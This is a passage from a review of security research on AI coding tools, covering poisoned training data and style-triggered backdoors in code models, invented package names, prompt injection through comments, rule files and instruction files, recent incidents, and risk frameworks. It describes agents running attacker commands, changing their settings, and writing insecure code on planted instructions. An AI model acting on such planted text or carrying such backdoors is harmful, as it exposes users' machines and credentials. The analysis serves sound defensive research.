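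Some attackers avoid the problem by tampering with the training data or the model before the victim writes a prompt. The victim then supplies the trigger, so it has to be something that victims write anyway.

### Poisoned training data

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), presented at USENIX Security 2021, was an early demonstration of attacks on two code completion models. One used the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the other was Pythia, which Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. The goal was to make the tool recommend an insecure option whenever a programmer faced a certain security decision. One such option was the encryption mode ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals patterns in the original.

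The attacker in this scenario never sees or changes the victim's code. The trigger is the line where the victim selects an encryption mode. For data poisoning, the attacker's repository must be popular enough for the model's developer to collect it. At the time, a Python repository with about 600 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, ranked among the 5,000 most popular, and some websites sold stars. For model poisoning, the attacker needs control over, for example, a server where the model is trained or the editor plugin that contains it.

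Most of the attacks used between 800 and 2,400 files. In one project, the GPT-2 model initially gave ECB a probability of 3.8% and the safer mode CBC 91.7%. Model poisoning raised the probability of ECB to 100% after rounding. Schuster and colleagues could restrict the attack to a single project by tying it to text that appeared in most of that project's files. In other projects, the poisoned model became less likely to suggest ECB. Its accuracy on unrelated completions barely changed, with the right answer among its top five suggestions 91.6% of the time, down from 92.6%. Yang and colleagues report success rates of up to 92.7% on Pythia and up to 100% on GPT-2 for data poisoning, which requires much less access.

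These results are now dated, and each model took about half a day to train on a single graphics card. The study measured the tool's suggestions but did not test whether programmers would accept them. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of the three projects in the case studies already misused encryption in other ways, so their programmers might well have accepted a bad suggestion made with high confidence.

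### How much data an attacker needs

Yang and colleagues consider data poisoning realistic only if the attacker controls less than 5% of the training data. They attribute this limit to research on practitioners and justify it by the attacker's limited resources and need to stay unnoticed. They therefore call two earlier attacks impractical, one that poisoned 5% to 20% of the data and another that poisoned 5% to 12%.

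The rule makes some sense for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small, selected set of examples. Five percent of 30,000 programming exercises is 1,500, which a dishonest contractor could perhaps write. But the rule makes little sense for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from text collected across the web. Five percent of a trillion tokens is 50 billion tokens. The poisoned documents in the experiments below average 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to plant about 30 million documents of that length. Even widespread tampering with Wikipedia would fall far short of 5%. According to an estimate cited in the same research, an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

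A percentage is also the wrong measure of how much data an attacker must poison. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and ran every combination three times.

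The planted documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The measure of the effect was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and the poisoned models ended above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, roughly 30,000 times less than the 5% limit.

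Two other sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate. The reviews from 2024 disagreed on whether larger models are harder to poison, and these experiments suggest that size alone offers no protection, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

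The main gap for code generators is that none of the three backdoors tested made a model write insecure code. A programmer will notice gibberish at once, so a useful attack would have to teach the model to write a subtle flaw that fits the surrounding program. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors survive further training.

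The experiments therefore suggest that an attacker needs far fewer documents than previously thought, but they do not show that a complete attack would succeed. A realistic threat model for pretraining should specify how many documents the attacker can get past the developer's selection and filtering, rather than their share of the data.

### Poisoned models with a coding style as trigger

An attacker can tamper with a finished model and give it away instead of poisoning its training data. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers at Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 by distributing a poisoned model on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Such an attacker has complete control over the model but not over what its users type, so a backdoor triggered by a strange phrase is of little use if nobody writes that phrase.

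*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the formatting of the victim's code as the trigger. Many programmers run software that automatically arranges spaces and line breaks in a fixed style. In the paper's sample of 100 leading Python repositories, 68% of the suitable ones required contributors to follow a style. A victim who uses the attacker's chosen style therefore activates the backdoor without doing anything unusual.

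The attacker wants the model to write code with one particular kind of vulnerability when the trigger style is present, and normal code otherwise. The attacker needs an openly available model, enough computing power to fine-tune it, and a way to persuade programmers to adopt the result, for example by advertising it as especially secure. The main test used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The table gives the share of completions with the intended vulnerability when the trigger style was present.

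| Vulnerability | Programs generated for the test | Real code for related tasks | Real code in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Injected operating-system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Injected scripts in web pages | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Injected database commands | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

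The paper's headline 95% comes from the first column, where the programs were generated for the test and involved the kind of task the vulnerability affects. On general code from real projects, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 83.2%. Part of the difference may be due to a lack of opportunity, since a program that never uses a database can't be vulnerable to injected database commands. Without the trigger style, at most 1.4% of the completions for general code had the vulnerability, so ordinary use would reveal little sign of the attack.

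The attack damaged the model's general ability more than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a loss of less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, another standard set of programming tasks. In the detailed results, the model poisoned for poor input checking fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The model poisoned for database commands lost 11.6 percentage points on HumanEval. A buyer who compared the poisoned model with the original might notice the drop, but the lower score would not reveal its cause.

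Asking the poisoned model for secure code had almost no effect. Fine-tuning a smaller model on secure programs helped only in some cases. The attack's success rate fell from 72.4% to 60.2% for database commands but stayed near 98% for poor input checking.

Checking the finished code is more promising than these results imply. Tran and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the analysis tool CodeQL found the intended vulnerability in the combined program, so a programmer who ran CodeQL with the same settings would have received a warning in every case they counted. The choice of tool matters, though, because they report that the attack withstands another tool, CodeShield. The hardest step for this attacker is getting programmers to download the model, and the study gives no evidence on how many would.

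### Package names that models invent

Some attackers need no access to the model, its training data or the prompt. Programs in Python and JavaScript usually rely on packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code generators sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register a harmful package under such a name and wait for somebody to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

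This scenario meets the conditions for a security problem, but unusually, the attacker does not have to supply any input. The victim's ordinary request is enough to make the model fail. The gain is large, since installing a package can let its author run code on the victim's machine. Checking that the package exists does not protect the victim once the attacker has registered it. Anyone with an email address can register a package for free, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a large search for invented names costs about $1,160 in model fees.

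*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often code generators name packages that do not exist. It checked the packages named in 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by three commercial models from OpenAI did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. In total, the models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

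An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many invented names are therefore predictable, and always choosing the model's most likely token would not eliminate them.

Churilov repeated the measurement in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of their package mentions were invented. DeepSeek, the openly available model, was no longer much worse than the others, but small models may still be. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python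 across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Giving the models retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%.

| Measurement | Models | Invented share of packages named |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three commercial models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Openly available models of the time | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five models tested in April 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
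| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | Eight models, some very small, Python only | 24.7% |

The rates depend on how researchers count. Spracklen and colleagues obtained package names mainly by asking the model which packages its code or the task required, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import lines in the answers, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. Import lines also cause errors, because the name in the code can differ from the name of the package. When Churilov corrected for this and checked every name against the live registries in November 2026, all five rates fell by about a fifth. In the study of defences, counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised the average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

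How the models rank also depends on whether the rate is calculated per package or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, at 2.15%, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once, if the registry allowed the name. The security company Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 16 JavaScript names among them. PyPI's rules also block some names.

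There is less evidence on whether victims would install such packages. Spracklen and colleagues assume that users trust the model's recommendations completely, but many programmers don't. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software. Churilov did not test agents. An agent that installs packages without asking gives the programmer no chance to object, though it may also look up the right name first.

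Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity so far. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The groups were too small to reveal a modest effect of publication.

At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

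## Attacks through the text that a coding assistant reads

An attacker may only have to file a bug report to carry out a prompt injection against a coding agent. When a programmer asks the agent to fix the bug, any instructions in the report become part of the prompt. Among attacks on code generators, this one comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a realistic threat. The attacker only has to put text where an assistant will later read it, and needs no access to the model, its training data or the victim's computer.

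### Who can write to an assistant

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes many places where an attacker can put instructions for a coding assistant to read. Any file in a project can carry them, and in one product even a file's name could. Programmers also import rule files, which tell an assistant how to write code for a project, and skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job. Many assistants read live material as well, such as web pages, chat messages and the output of outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Commercial assistants have had publicly registered vulnerabilities in each of these areas.

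Anyone with a week-old GitHub account can publish a skill by writing a text file, and nobody reviews it. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public collections and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* ranks attackers by what they can do. The weakest can only place content where others will find it, such as in bug reports, code comments or documentation. A stronger attacker can also publish tools and extensions, and the strongest can intercept network traffic too. The attacks in the controlled studies below require only the weakest attacker's abilities.

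### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model has no separate channel for data, unlike a database, which can receive a customer's name separately from the query. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides the model's input into a part D that the developer wrote and a part U from untrusted sources. The model computes the probability of its output y from both together, P(y | D, U), and nothing in the input reliably marks which words belong to which part.

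Developers have tried to separate instructions from data by training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, or by labeling outside text in the prompt and telling the model to treat it as data. Either method can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. But the model still computes every token from all the text in its context, so neither method separates instructions from data as firmly as a database does.

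The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. Programmers import rule files because they want the assistant to follow them, and they may also want it to do the remaining work described in a comment. The same words can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote them. For example, the reversed security advice that made SVEN and SafeCoder write less secure code is an attack only if somebody other than the user put it there.

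### Two goals and three controlled studies

An attacker can use the text that a coding assistant reads to make it write insecure code, or to make an agent do something harmful, such as copying passwords to another computer. A harmful action takes effect at once, and developers can try to block it by limiting what the agent may do. Insecure code does no harm until someone runs it, which gives reviewers time to find the flaw. However, writing it looks like ordinary work, so limits on the agent's actions will not stop it.

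Munir and colleagues studied insecure code, as did *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026). *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a test system called AIShellJack to study harmful commands.

| | Munir and colleagues | Del Orbe and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | A code comment | Comments, documentation, names or example code | A rule file that the programmer imports |
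| Systems tested | Ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | CodeT5+, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | The Cursor editor and GitHub Copilot |
| Runs | 14,000, half of them without an attack | 2,800, a quarter of them without an attack | 2,826, all with an attack |
| What counts as success | The program has a weakness of at least medium severity | The program has a vulnerability | The agent runs a command that matches the attacker's aim |
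| Success rate | 77.4% to 92.3%, depending on the model | 37.4% on average | 41.1% to 84.1%, depending on the product, model and project |
| Rate of insecure code without an attack | 1.7% to 5.1% | 3.5% on average | Does not apply |

### Planted text and insecure code

Munir and colleagues gave each model 700 small, unfinished Python web applications. Where the code was missing, a comment described an insecure way to complete the program. The models always chose the most likely token, and five detectors then checked the completed programs for weaknesses. Between 86% and 91% of the vulnerable programs had a weakness that the detectors rated as high or critical severity.

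One detector searched for fixed patterns, which might have matched the requested flaws too closely. Without it, the success rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. In all three pairs of models that could be compared before and after training to follow instructions, the trained version was less vulnerable, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. The tendency to follow such comments therefore existed before that training.

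The main problem with this test is that the prompt told the model to complete every part marked with such a comment, so the planted comment was in effect the user's request and the model had no reason to distrust it. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their result as a measure of compliance rather than the success rate of a complete attack. A stricter test would give the model an innocent request from the programmer and put the attacker's instruction in a separate file.

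The comparison with ordinary tasks also exaggerates the effect of the comment. In every attacked program, user input reached a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to write a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues warn that the 17- to 49-fold difference between the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the comment with that of the task. Changing only the comment in the same program would separate the two effects.

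All ten models are small by current standards. The paper includes one example from a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused a direct request for an insecure feature in July 2026 but wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model that refuses a request in chat may still fulfill it when completing code.

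Del Orbe and colleagues compared three kinds of hostile context with a neutral one. The hostile contexts gave an insecure instruction, hinted that security was unimportant, or contained a vulnerable example for the model to imitate.

| Share of programs with a vulnerability | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Hint | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
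| Vulnerable example | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |

GPT-4 followed most of the direct instructions to write insecure code but seldom acted on the hint. This matters in practice because a reviewer is more likely to notice a direct instruction than a hint. The two commercial models wrote no vulnerable programs in the neutral context, yet they were the most susceptible to direct instructions. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may also have made these models more likely to follow harmful ones, but they did not test this explanation. The matched pairs in Munir and colleagues' study do not support it.

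The two studies also differ on where the planted text has to be. In Del Orbe and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 62.1% of the time when the text came just before the function to be written and 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens away. Munir and colleagues found that their comments worked anywhere in the file, but they had prompted the model to look for such comments, which may explain the difference.

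The exact percentages from Del Orbe and colleagues are unreliable. Their average of 37.4% counts each model equally, although GPT-4 had 300 runs and the two small models had 1,000 each. Weighting the models by their number of runs gives about 31%. The tables are also inconsistent. The three rates given above for GPT-4 have a mean of 33.3%, and each kind of context had the same number of runs, so its overall rate under attack should also be 33.3%, but another table gives 40.0%. The effect is too large to result from these discrepancies, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

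### Checking the prompt and the program

Both studies tested whether automatic checks could catch the attack. Munir and colleagues checked only the finished program. Bandit, a common analysis tool for Python, flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable programs. A tool that traces how user input moves through the code flagged 32.1%, and a small language model used as a judge flagged 71.0%. Together the three flagged 78.4%. They had an advantage, because they were also among the five detectors used to define which programs were vulnerable. When the researchers repeated the calculation to remove this advantage, the combined figure fell to 74.5%.

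On average, 85% of the attacked programs were vulnerable. If the checks miss about 22% of those, 18% of all attacked programs are vulnerable and still pass the checks, which is several times the rate on ordinary tasks.

Del Orbe and colleagues checked the prompt as well as the program. Before generation, their system looks for suspicious wording, contradictions with security requirements and other warning signs. Afterwards it analyses the code and compares it with a program generated from a clean context. The checks took about half a second in total and gave these results on 560 test cases that the researchers had not used to tune the system:

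| Check | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Program only | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| Both | 89.1% | 0.3% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% on 560 cases amounts to one or two false alarms at most, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The test cases also came from the same experiment as the tuning cases and used the same kinds of hostile wording, which an attacker who knows about the filter would avoid.

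Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% could be a nuisance if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts contain an attack. The system would catch about 89 of them and raise about 300 false alarms. Roughly three out of four warnings would then be wrong, and programmers may start to ignore them.

### Planted text and harmful commands

AIShellJack tests complete products, which makes it more realistic than the two studies of insecure code. In each test, Liu and colleagues added a harmful task to a rule file and opened the file with a real open-source project. They asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules and recorded its commands for up to three minutes. The 314 harmful tasks came from a public collection that security teams use to test their defences. They covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do once inside a system.

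The researchers set both products to run commands without asking the user. In Cursor's automatic mode, in which the product chooses the model, the success rate across five projects ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. Excluding one category with only three tasks, the attacks succeeded most often when the task was to explore the computer, at 91.1%. Tasks for stealing passwords and keys succeeded 68.2% of the time. Tasks for sending data out succeeded 55.6% of the time, but there were only nine of these among the 314 tasks. Agents may have carried out exploration tasks more often because exploring a computer is also part of ordinary programming.

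An attack counted as successful even if the agent's commands only partly matched the one the attacker intended. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases, but found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action. Applying that share to the overall success rates of 41% to 84% gives about 37% to 75% for complete attacks.

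Failed attacks rarely stopped partway through. In most of them, the agent ran no commands or only those that the programmer's task required. The cause isn't always clear, because an agent that recognised the attack would leave the same record as one that overlooked the instruction, and Liu and colleagues did not have the agents' reasoning for most runs. In one case where they could see the reasoning, the agent called the operation sensitive and asked the user to review the commands.

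The attacker's wording affected the success rate far more than the programmer's did. Across five versions of the planted text, the number of successful attacks ranged from 0 to 19 out of 20, while across five versions of the programmer's request it ranged only from 15 to 19. The headline rates come from a version of the planted text that worked well, so they do not show how often a clumsy attacker would succeed. But the planted text used no technical disguise, and a skilled attacker could keep trying until something worked.

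### The product, its permissions and its user

The same model behaved differently in different products. On one of the projects, Liu and colleagues compared two models in both editors:

| Model | Success rate in Cursor | Success rate in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) | 41.1% |

Each figure comes from 314 tests, so chance could explain a gap of about eight points but not gaps this large. Something in the product must be responsible, such as its instructions to the model or the way it presents files. The software around the model also affected results in Mahmud and colleagues' tests of bug repair, so results for models tested without such software, like those of Munir and colleagues, may not hold for a particular assistant.

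Asking the user to approve every command should stop many of these attacks, as long as the user keeps reading the commands. Liu and colleagues switched this protection off, partly because the tests had to run automatically and partly because many programmers do the same to save time. Their results therefore apply to people who let an agent work unattended.

User approval has also failed in practice. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a project's configuration file run code before the user was asked whether to trust the project. A flaw in Copilot let planted text switch on automatic approval. Companies can repair such flaws, but new ones keep appearing. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight in September, affecting seven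 coding agents. They let a project run an attacker's commands through the settings of Git, the program that keeps a project's history. Four of the eight had no fix at the time. Because the weakness is in how the products handle these settings, the attacks would probably have worked even if the model had ignored every planted instruction.

Keeping the agent away from the command line is not enough, because an attack can also get harmful commands into the project's source code, where they would run when the programmer next started the program. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack, and the agent wrote code with the harmful content in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). They did not test whether programmers would notice the harmful commands before running the program. Even if programmers missed them, a sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the computer, could limit the damage.

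The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the three studies had programmers review the agent's work as they would on the job. Munir and colleagues assume that nobody catches the flaw, and cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. That experiment is a reason to doubt casual review, but it did not measure how many planted flaws would get past a team's normal checks.

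The models in these studies are also out of date. Liu and colleagues chose theirs in May 2025, and Del Orbe and colleagues' strongest model was GPT-4. The success rates are not reliable estimates for the agents of late 2026, whose developers have had time to train against such attacks. A test from October 2026, which followed a real incident, is more informative about those agents.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

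On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack the company had found on a customer's computer. Somebody had placed a file of instructions for coding agents in the Downloads folder. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), by the anoni.net community, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It told OpenAI's Codex agent to change its settings, connect to a server of the attacker's choice and install a malicious package from npm. Forever Security's software blocked the installation, and npm later removed the package.

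The researchers then repeated the attack in an isolated environment, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests. That change would have exposed the user's login to the attacker. Because the files and the harmful actions were different, the two rates do not show which agent is safer. Both widely used products still followed planted instructions in the autumn of 2026.

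The attack works only if the agent reads the file. Codex follows such a file only in trusted folders, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Running agents in Downloads may be fairly common. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Forever Security's customers start coding agents in that folder, with more than 1,300 sessions of Claude Code alone.

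How the file reached the computer is unknown. Forever Security showed that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click from the user. The company presents this as the route of the attack in the title and summary of its report, but did not establish that it happened in this case. It sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Its argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch is debatable, since a product could ask the user before following instructions from a folder of downloaded files.

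### Criminal campaigns against software projects

The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers larger-scale criminal activity. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that Google considers coding tools a main target and links their rapid adoption to several large attacks on shared software in 2025 and early 2026. One reason is that programmers who work faster with AI probably examine other people's packages less carefully.

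Much of the warning concerns a group that Google calls UNC6780, which attacks for money. It has planted malware in packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software. The malware steals passwords and access keys, including those for AI tools, and the group sells them to other criminals. The group also hides files in the folders that coding assistants use. According to SecurityBrief US, some were configuration files that led assistants to run the attackers' scripts.

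In this campaign, the malware wrote the files for the assistants, so the attackers already had code running on the machine or in the project. The assistant gave them another way to run commands, one that blends in with a programmer's normal activity, but it was not necessarily how they first got in.

The group also planted text in code comments to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. The best single check in Munir and colleagues' study, described above, was a language model that read the finished program, and planted text can mislead a model used this way. Conventional analysis tools do not follow instructions in comments, but they caught far fewer of the vulnerable programs.

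### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Some attacks on users of coding assistants do not depend on how a model responds to text. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor. At most 5,000 people may have received it, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The extension sent details about the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up permanent remote access. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because that required administrator rights the extension lacked.

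Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to another company, Fireworks. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, a few of which still contained passwords or keys. These gave the attacker access to further systems, where they found the credential needed to place the false extension in the marketplace. Anthropic had not published the extension, and Cursor found no vulnerability in Anthropic's product.

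This was a serious attack on the users of a coding assistant, but it did not depend on a model misreading anything, because the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. A perfectly robust model would not have helped, but better protection of keys and a check of the extension's origin might have. Counting such cases as failures of robustness would make the models look less robust than they are and draw attention away from these defences.

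### What incident reports leave out

The cases from Google and Forever Security show that criminals now write instructions for coding agents, which laboratory studies could not show. The cases do not show how often the instructions work. Forever Security found the malicious file on a computer that its software was monitoring. The same file may have been on many other computers where the agent never read it or refused to follow its instructions, and nobody would have reported those. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, because an agent acts with the user's permissions and its commands can look like the user's.

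Attacks that aim to make an assistant write insecure code are even harder to find afterwards. A vulnerability caused by a planted comment looks like any other programming mistake, and the comment may be gone by the time anyone discovers the vulnerability. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

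## From failure rates to risk

The headline attack success rates in the previous section run from 37% to 92%. The harm a company should expect from its coding agent also depends on how often the agent reads an attacker's text, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone checks its work.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and can merge code (add it to the project's shared version) without review. Exposure is how often the hazard has a chance to cause harm, for example the number of outside reports the agent reads in a year. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a list of scenarios, each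 with its probability and consequences.

A robustness test covers only a small part of that list, so a fragile model can carry less risk than a robust one. Suppose a student uses a fragile model to write scripts that sort holiday photos. Half of all attacks on the model succeed, but the student encounters only one attack every ten years and would lose $200 if it succeeded, so the expected loss is $10 a year. Now suppose a bank uses a model that resists 99% of attacks. If the bank's agent encounters 100 attacks a year and each successful one costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

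### The same success rate in five arrangements

The calculation for the bank multiplies five inputs:

Expected loss per year = T · a · s · m · c

T is the number of tasks the agent handles in a year, a is the share of tasks that contain an attack, and s is the attack success rate. m is the share of successful attacks that later checks miss, and c is the average loss from each missed attack. In the table, T is 10,000 and s is always 1%.

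| Arrangement | Attacks read per year | Successful attacks | Missed by checks | Loss from each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside bug reports, merges without review, changes go live | 100 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but a reviewer catches 90% of bad changes | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| As in the first row, but changes reach only a test server | 100 | 1 | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
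| As in the first row, but the agent reads only reports from staff | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| All three safeguards | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | $20,000 | $20 |

The expected loss differs by a factor of 50,000 between the first and last rows, although the model is equally easy to attack in both. All the numbers are invented. A real bank could count T in its logs, estimate s by testing, and measure m by slipping known flaws into the review queue, though few companies do this last step. It would mostly have to assume a and c.

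Multiplying the inputs also assumes that they do not affect each other. An attack subtle enough to fool the agent may fool the reviewer more often than an average mistake would, and the second row would then understate the risk. Results also vary around the average by chance. If the bank faces 100 attacks a year and each has a 1% chance of success, it has a 37% chance of a year without any successful attack, so one such year is weak evidence that its risk is low.

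Published frameworks differ in which of these inputs they require. The bank's agent in the first row, which merges code into a payment service without review, can serve as an example for all of them.

### Hazard analysis at OpenAI

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early model that shares its name with the company's current agent. They first tested what the model could do, because judging how likely a failure is requires knowing this. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and whether its program was correct often depended on a single word in the request.

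They then listed hazards from several sources, including the model's applications, its design and its legal position. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination, called the hazard risk index, leads to a decision:

| Decision | Grades |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop and correct at once | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
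| Undesirable: senior management decides | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

One hazard in Khlaaf and colleagues' sample is that a programmer's prompt contains a bug and the model adds more, which leaves users of the finished software with a security problem. They graded it 2B, which would stop the product. They expected analysis tools, targeted training and better documentation to lower it to 2C, which would let management decide. However, they write that the effect of such controls on the index is still an open question.

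A vulnerable payment service could seriously affect many people, so the severity for the bank's agent would probably be 2. An assessor who rates a successful attack "probable" gets 2B and must stop the agent, while one who rates it "occasional" gets 2C. The student's photo scripts might be 4C, which needs no review.

The grades also become outdated as models improve. Khlaaf and colleagues gave 1E to the hazard that hostile groups might use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, because Codex could only handle small, tightly specified problems. That reason would not apply to an agent that completes a day's work on its own.

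### Putting numbers on perturbations

Khlaaf and colleagues used letters because they often had no data for a calculation. An earlier framework asks whoever deploys a model to supply the numbers. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, object to measuring robustness by the smallest perturbation that causes an error, because this ignores how likely the perturbation is and how much damage the error does. They define risk as the average damage over inputs and perturbations:

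ρ = E[L(f(x + δ))]

Here x is an input drawn from those the model will receive in use, δ is a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution, f is the model, and L is the damage its output causes. For a code generator, x + δ would be an altered prompt. A tester estimates ρ by sampling inputs and perturbations, running the model and averaging the damage.

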